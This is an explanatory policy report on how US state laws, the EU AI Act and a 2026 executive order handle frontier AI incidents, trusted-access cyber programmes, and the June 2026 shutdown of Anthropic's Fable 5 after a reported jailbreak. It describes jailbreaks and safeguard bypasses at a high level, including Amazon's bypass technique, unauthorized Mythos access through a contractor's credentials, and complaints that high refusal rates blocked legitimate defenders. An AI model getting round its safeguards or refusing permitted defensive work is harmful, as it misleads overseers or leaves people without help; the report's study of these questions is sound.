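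Two draft bills in Congress would override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from June, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September. Unless Congress enacts such a bill or a court intervenes, providers have to follow the state rules.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

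The EU AI Act covers providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Article 55 requires providers of such models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must protect the models against theft and tampering. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental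 rights.

The Act does not give a number of days. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. A signatory's deadline for a first report depends on what happened:

| Event involving the model | Deadline after the provider learns of the model's involvement |
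|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, including theft of its weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to an incident is enough to trigger the duty to report it. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

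The Commission also has powers that the American state laws do not give state agencies. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. If the provider ignores the Commission's request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

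Providers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 between those dates, so the duties applied at launch, but the Commission could not yet fine the company or restrict the model. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### A jailbreak that causes no harm

Suppose a customer jailbreaks a frontier model and gets working exploit code, a program that uses a flaw in other software. The provider finds the conversation the next day. The customer has not used the code, and nobody has been harmed.

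None of the four laws requires an incident report in this case:

| Law | Incident report required? | Who receives reports of qualifying incidents | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Duties on large developers begin on 1 January 2028 |
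| EU AI Act | No, but a Code signatory may have to update its model report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force and enforceable |

Under California's law, a customer's bypass of a model's safeguards is not an incident if it causes no actual harm. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require such harm, and the fourth, which does not, covers a model that deceives its developer. New York's definition and the four kinds of incident in the Illinois law lead to the same result.

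California's lawmakers added this limit through amendments, which narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

This limit keeps minor reports from overwhelming the agencies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, even universal jailbreaks are not rare, so a duty to report every successful prompt would produce many reports of harmless cases. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

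But the limit also means that a state may learn of a dangerous weakness only after someone has used it. This fits poorly with one of SB 53's stated aims, to let the government respond when models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. A duty to report only severe jailbreaks, such as universal ones that unlock help with weapons, would serve that aim better. Lawmakers would need an agreed scale of severity, and none of these laws contains one.

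The EU result is less clear-cut. The incident is not serious under the Act, because it led to no harm. However, signatories to the Code must use safeguards robust enough to withstand jailbreaking, and must give the AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. If the jailbreak seriously undermines that explanation, the provider must update the report. The Code lists near misses among the events that can make an update necessary. A jailbreak that produced one simple exploit probably would not require an update, but one that reliably enabled advanced attacks might.

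Suppose the customer then uses the code to direct an attack that wipes a manufacturer's computers and causes €20 million of damage. California would still not require a report, because the damage is far below $1 billion and a person directed the attack. In the EU, however, the provider would probably have to report serious harm to property within 15 days, or within five if the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model.

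A provider with no duty to report a jailbreak may still choose to tell the authorities, as Anthropic has promised to do for significant ones. SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. This protection could apply even when the company itself has nothing it must report.

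### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), deals mainly with models that could help people attack computer systems.

It directs the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The test measures the danger more directly than a count of computing operations would, but outsiders cannot check the threshold. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. A model that is dangerous only because it could help with biological weapons would apparently not qualify.

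Developers of covered models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose these partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. Because these partners get access before the public does, the government may first get access more than 30 days before public release.

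A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also gave the Commerce Secretary a consulting role that was not in the draft.

The order separately directs the Treasury to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to set up a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, decide which are most urgent and help distribute fixes. In the exploit code example, the provider could voluntarily report the flaw in the other company's software so that company could fix it, but the report would not fix the weakness in the provider's own safeguards.

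The attorney general must also prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This requirement targets the customer, while the state laws and the EU Act place duties on the provider.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models should be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section. A later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, which include export control law. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

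The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that the scheme is voluntary in practice. It points out that Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but still received the June order. The firm concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out. Anthropic's case also shows that taking part offers limited protection, although Anthropic cooperated before the formal framework existed.

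### How the government has carried out the order

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. In early August, an official said they had finished it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

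On 4 August, more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, met officials at the White House to review the framework. 高 reports that officials told them it would not, for now, cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The framework therefore leaves out models whose makers cannot monitor or cut off anyone who has downloaded a copy. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been final.

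Before the meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain how it evaluated models and to justify the restrictions on Anthropic. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the approach "soft compliance". In Ji's view, companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in a model.

The administration kept the framework secret into the autumn, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented both as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

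Two weeks later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. It said the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Because the text is secret, outsiders cannot tell how far the agencies have kept the scheme voluntary.

### Identifying customers at cloud companies

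The main US proposal to make technology companies identify their customers covered cloud computing, the rental of processing power and storage. Egan and Heim argued for such checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They reasoned that cloud companies were well placed to notice who was building a frontier model, because training one takes an enormous amount of computing power.

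Egan and Heim also saw a gap in export controls, because a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips might still rent them over the internet. Checks by cloud companies could close this gap more precisely than a ban on chip sales, because cloud companies can limit how much computing power a customer uses and suspend access at any time. Egan and Heim wanted the checks to apply only above a high threshold of computing power, to spare ordinary customers.

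The Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule in January 2024. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), US cloud companies would have to find out whether each customer was foreign before opening an account. The proposal did not exempt customers who rented only a little computing power. For a foreign customer, the company would:

- collect the customer's name, address, email address, phone number and payment details
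- identify any individual who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it
- verify these identities and record the internet addresses used to reach the account
- keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

Foreign companies reselling the service would have to run similar checks. Cloud companies would also have to report the training of certain large AI models.

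The proposal would have done little to identify the customers of a company like Anthropic. It covered services that let customers run software of their choosing, such as rented servers. Someone who only sends prompts to Claude cannot do this, so Anthropic's direct subscribers would probably have fallen outside the rule. AWS would have had to check the identities of foreign customers who rented its servers, but not those of people using a product that one of these customers had built on Claude.

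The proposal also defined foreigners differently from the June 2026 order, because it treated anyone located in the United States as a "US person". A French engineer on a temporary work visa in San Francisco would have been a US person under the proposed rule but a foreign national under the order. A cloud company that fully complied with the proposed rule would therefore still have lacked some of the information needed to apply the order.

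The Commerce Department did not finalise the rule, which AGORA lists as proposed but not enacted. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them in January 2025, and AGORA's *EO 14110* lists it as defunct. The other, Executive Order 13984, came from Trump's first term and was the original basis for the identity checks, so the revocation did not by itself rule out the checks.

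### Whether providers must identify their users

Outside export controls, on which BIS issued a new rule in November 2026, none of the measures described here requires a model provider to identify its users. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such duty, though New York requires large developers to disclose their owners, including anyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held developer. The EU's Code mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard but leaves the choice to the provider.

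Providers still have legal reasons to check who their customers are. US sanctions, for example, forbid business with certain people and companies, and a provider that knows nothing about its customers could violate them by accident. But sanctions law does not set out a general procedure for AI companies to identify customers.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to keep the promises it makes in its published framework. For example, if a developer promises to verify customers' identities before giving them access to dangerous capabilities and then fails to do so, the attorney general could seek a penalty, even though the law did not require the developer to make that promise.

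## Sorting customers into levels of access, September 2025 to June 2026

Defenders and attackers send models much the same requests, so uniform restrictions either block defenders or help attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the code's owner or from an intruder.

In September 2025, Anthropic excluded some customers because of who owned them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave vetted customers models with fewer restrictions, an arrangement known as trusted access.

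### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms already barred the use of Claude in China and other unsupported regions, but Chinese companies kept using it through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the bar to any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

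Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff prefer. It also worried that subsidiaries would distil Claude. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but the older ban on use within the country had already limited them.

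The rule depends on who owns a company, regardless of its users' nationality. A Singapore firm wholly owned by a Shanghai company is barred even if all its staff are American, while a Chinese citizen working for a French bank in Paris can use the bank's Claude account. A firm with a 40% Chinese corporate shareholder passes the numerical test but might still fail the broader test of control. Anthropic could apply the rule without recording any user's nationality, which was the deciding criterion in the June 2026 order.

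A provider can fairly easily check who owns an honest customer. The distillers Anthropic exposed in 2026 used fraudulent accounts, so although the ownership rule gave Anthropic grounds to ban them, it did little to help find them.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would meet fewer refusals in security work, and a few invited organisations could get more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the most thoroughly vetted customers. OpenAI had trained this version of its main model to refuse less and to analyse finished programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful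 cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them.

By May there were three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites:

- Standard GPT-5.5 refused to write a program that exploits the flaw, and offered help with detecting and fixing it.
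- GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit, along with a vulnerable server to try it on. It refused to run the exploit against a live website.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the live website and tested it on a local server.

OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Customers who went through the stricter vetting mainly got fewer refusals.

Also in May, OpenAI made trusted access part of a wider cybersecurity initiative called Daybreak, which CyberScoop described as a more open but still gated alternative to Anthropic's approach. In August it reorganised the levels into two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often each version completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login system or combining several exploits:

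| Access | What changes | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | OpenAI removes the separate cyber checks around the model | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | The customer gets a model trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Blue hardly changes the result because the model's own training still leads it to decline these requests. Blue could still help with ordinary defensive work such as analysing malware, which the test leaves out and where the outer checks can be the main obstacle. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the advanced requests, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

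OpenAI later became stricter with its strongest models. By late November, according to its help pages, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept their standard safeguards for customers with Blue access. Only Red access reduced refusals on those models, and individuals could not apply for it.

### Checking people and vouching for staff

Individuals who apply to OpenAI must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They submit a photo of a government identity document, which the identity-checking company Persona processes (Willison 2026). Simon Willison, a software developer, also found OpenAI's April announcement "difficult to follow".

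A criminal who could not pass this check might steal an approved account instead. OpenAI therefore required individuals with access to the most permissive models to replace passwords with passkeys from 1 June (*Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026). Passkeys are cryptographic credentials that a fake login page cannot capture. OpenAI at first accepted passkeys stored on a phone or computer, but then decided to require a physical security key, which prevents the passkey from being copied to another device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline as 1 September, but OpenAI's troubleshooting page later gave existing users until 1 October.

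For organisations, Persona carries out a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI then decides whether the company is eligible and for which tier. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that access is off by default, and the company's own administrators turn it on for particular staff or projects. At first, instead of giving everyone a hardware key, a company could attest that its single sign-on (one login for all its software) resisted phishing. OpenAI therefore relies on the company to choose trustworthy employees and protect their accounts.

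By default, OpenAI also blocks a customer's software from reaching GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cyber model, unless the software connects from an internet address on an approved list.

Customers may not resell trusted access or build it into their own products. Security consultancies work for clients, so OpenAI made separate arrangements for firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), these partners can use the models on a client's behalf, but the client gets no direct access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that by September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak.

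### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group that it chose itself. In early April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new class above Opus. Project Glasswing, as the programme was called, was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before other companies released models with similar skills. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners.

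Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June 2026, after the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access to the model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), the expansion brought the total to about 200, and Anthropic declined to name the new participants.

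Classifiers monitored Glasswing partners' use of the model for signs of misuse but did not block it, according to *Project Glasswing*, an outside summary of Anthropic's technical documentation for the model.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two models have different names only because their safeguards differ. From 9 June, Glasswing partners could upgrade from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5 and less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

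The fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation. The great majority of sessions involved no fallback, and in those Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

Anthropic also planned to give a small number of life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards. It had seen the need in its own tests, where Mythos-class models were good at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus that carries gene therapies. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A gene therapy researcher needs this ability but not help with hacking, so Anthropic can remove restrictions by subject.

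Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, only the safeguards separate an ordinary Fable 5 subscriber from the abilities of Mythos 5. A universal jailbreak for cybersecurity would therefore give that subscriber roughly what a vetted partner has. Before launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards for rewards without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. OpenAI trains its cyber models separately, but this doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because its ordinary model evidently has many of the same skills. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on some of OpenAI's own security tests.

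Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards also seems to have grown quickly. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. A week later it called Fable 5's safeguards robust enough for general release. The two statements are easier to reconcile if Anthropic meant in the first that safeguards were not yet precise enough, since Fable 5's classifiers block many harmless requests.

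### What vetting can and cannot prevent

Vetting makes abuse harder. The proxy networks that resold Claude could replace a banned account almost at once, but someone banned from Daybreak needs another hardware key and another identity that will pass the check. Vetting also makes abuse easier to trace, because investigators start with a verified person or company and a stated purpose they can compare with the account's activity.

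An insider can still let other people in. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. Fortune (2026) reports that they guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training company. Bloomberg's source said that the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The group had access until at least 21 April, when Bloomberg's story appeared, and vetting the 50 partners more carefully would not have kept the group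 out.

Hardware keys protect people who sign in, but software usually connects with an access key that thieves can copy, as the suspected ShinyHunters criminals did. OpenAI's list of approved internet addresses should stop many thieves from using a copied key, but not those working from inside the customer's network.

A provider can enforce a ban on resale only if it notices the resale. OpenAI acknowledged in April that it may know less about who is using its models and why when customers come through another company's platform, and warned that it might limit access there. By November it offered Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock, but still approved each customer itself.

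A verified identity also does not prove that a particular job is legitimate. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their own systems, but a qualified tester could use the same model to attack a company that never hired them. OpenAI asks customers for legal attestations and monitors their use, but it often cannot independently confirm who owns the target. The identity check can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, and their owners had to apply again.

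### Defenders' complaints about exclusion

Many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI conceded that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work and offered Daybreak as the remedy, but only customers it approves can use it. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and a customer who fails verification cannot get support staff to overturn the result.

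Glasswing drew sharper criticism because it was so small. Liverton Security, a security firm, considered complaints about who was included legitimate and warned that the project concentrated a powerful offensive tool in a few hands. It also cited the security analyst Rich Mogull, who expected adversaries to reach similar capabilities soon. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If the head start is that short, excluding most defenders wastes much of it.

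Anthropic did not dispute the need, estimating that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably require the most advanced cyber tools, at least a thousand times the number it had admitted. It argued that stronger and more precise safeguards had to come first. It also promised to add more partners and expand its Cyber Verification Program, which grants access for specific defensive tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that security teams could later apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several models, including Mythos 5.1.

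OpenAI rejected the idea that a provider should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could apply automatically to large numbers of people. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, beginning with US organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. The subsidy makes Daybreak affordable for them, but they still have to pass the vetting, and some will lack the specialist staff to use it.

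## The Amazon report and the order to Anthropic, 9 to 12 June 2026

Much of what the public knows about the four days from Fable 5's release to its shutdown comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, and *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved. Most of these people were anonymous, and the two sides contradict each other on several points.

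| Eastern Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass | Herrera and Nolan |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls officials to share its report | Axios |
| 11 June, evening, to 12 June, morning | At least five other companies call officials | Axios |
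| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | Axios, citing an official |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios, citing an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control letter | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

### How the warning reached the government

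On 10 June, before Amazon claimed a bypass, a well-known figure announced on X that they had defeated Fable 5's safety controls, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Anthropic believes the order was based on Amazon's report.

Amazon's researchers found their bypass while stress-testing Fable 5, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Jassy had a call with White House officials about something else. According to two sources familiar with Amazon, he mentioned the bypass and the officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers.

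Much less is known about the other companies, which Axios did not name. Axios described at least five in addition to Amazon, while GeekWire counts Amazon as one of the five. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. Several independent discoveries would help explain the government's alarm. However, Anthropic understood on 12 June that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and it denied that the technique exposed any abilities unique to Mythos.

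### The talks on 12 June

The two sides disagree about when the talks began. An administration official said they started early on Friday and went on for hours, but a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. If that was the 1 p.m. call, Anthropic had heard nothing from the government that morning.

Accounts also differ on when the 90 minutes began. If they began with the 1 p.m. phone call, the deadline passed at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived. The Decoder instead counts them from the letter, which would put the deadline shortly before 7 p.m. The phone call is the more likely starting point, because Anthropic recalls that the order took effect immediately, which leaves no room for a grace period, and Herrera and Nolan also place the ultimatum before the letter.

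Accounts differ on whether officials could reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An official claimed the company had said he was at a wellness retreat and unavailable. The source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's later, fuller account of Amodei's conversations with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the official, Lutnick called Amodei at President Trump's direction, told him to resolve the problem fast and warned him that the letter was coming. After reading it, Amodei realised that Anthropic would have to take the models offline and called back Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

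If the official's account is right, the order was meant to cause the worldwide shutdown, although its text restricted only foreigners. In the letter, Lutnick gave a narrower reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

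The Commerce Department did not have other agencies review the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### Amazon's part

Amazon had several roles in this episode:

- As an investor, it had put $13 billion into Anthropic since 2023 and planned to add up to $20 billion more.
- As a cloud company, it offered Fable 5 to its own customers through Bedrock.
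- As a customer, it belonged to the first group of Project Glasswing partners.
- As a tester, it looked for ways past Fable 5's safeguards.

Amazon has not explained why it went to the government. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks and that Amazon keeps those discussions private. Herrera and Nolan's sources suggest that Jassy raised the bypass almost by chance. But Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for feedback before Jassy's call. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests at the government's request.

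The order hurt Amazon's own business, which lost Fable 5 on Bedrock, and any lasting damage to Anthropic would also hurt Amazon's investment. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls, though they thought he almost certainly knew of the tension between Anthropic and the administration. Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations. One Amazon engineer said some colleagues joked that the company had "snitched", while others were sorry they had never got to use Fable 5.

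It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's monitoring had noticed the bypass. In its statement on 12 June, the company described monitoring meant to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly, and cited its 30-day retention rule as part of this. It did not say then, or in its longer account on 30 June, whether the monitoring had flagged the Amazon researchers. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, so the researchers' requests may have been hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Reviewers might also have seen the requests and decided that a trusted partner's tests needed no action.

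### The administration's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the administration's case on X the next day. *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, quotes his claim that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5. Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused."

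Sacks argued that Anthropic was being inconsistent by promoting Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation and then calling a jailbreak of it minor. Both the partner and the government considered the jailbreak serious. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). He said that the administration had acted reluctantly and that it hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return to general release as soon as possible.

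Unnamed officials were angrier. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) takes its title from an official who said that some in the administration had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and now regretted it. The official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first flatly refused to do anything. Another source thought the government would never have acted if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort, after they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them.

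Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honour Executive Order 14409. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the order. This complaint is weaker because the order asked only for voluntary cooperation. Agencies also had until August to design the framework, so in mid-June there was little specific for a company to comply with.

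### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and had checked that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. It had received no report of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The security specialist Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted.

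A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned release date and that the government had not objected. Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval. Government testers had also helped attack the safeguards before launch. The claim of approval is hard to assess without knowing who gave it and what they had seen, and officials who gave approval before 9 June could not have taken Amazon's finding into account.

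Anthropic objected more broadly that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. It had warned at launch that no developer could prevent all jailbreaks, so applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

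An administration official gave Axios a partial answer to this, saying that other companies' models did not threaten national security in the same way because they had not passed the level set by Mythos. On that view, only models as capable as Mythos would face the stricter standard. But this justifies the order only if the bypass gave users some of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and Anthropic denied that it did.

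The conflicting claims about whether Anthropic refused can be partly reconciled. Sources close to the company say it never refused to fix the issue, but Anthropic confirmed in its statement that it disputed the need for a recall, and both models were still running when the letter arrived. Anthropic could not realistically have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the demand to fix or withdraw the models was in practice a demand to withdraw them. Amodei may have declined to do that while remaining willing to fix them, but officials who considered the flaw urgent would have seen little difference between this and refusing to fix it.

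### Suspicions about China and about motive

Amazon's report came when trust between Anthropic and the national security agencies was already low. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and the administration had approved it. The company then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. Some news outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which replied that there was "no basis" for linking it with China.

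The White House told Axios it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over access by a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off a global telecommunications firm quickly when asked, without any such threat. The Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered a measure that some officials already wanted.

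Albergotti's source gave another reason for the order, a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain how it gained access. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

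### Effects on customers, cloud companies and staff

Anthropic's other models kept working, so ordinary subscribers could go back to an older one, but security teams lost more. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. In Gloster's view, the shutdown further reduced the limited time they had to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI.

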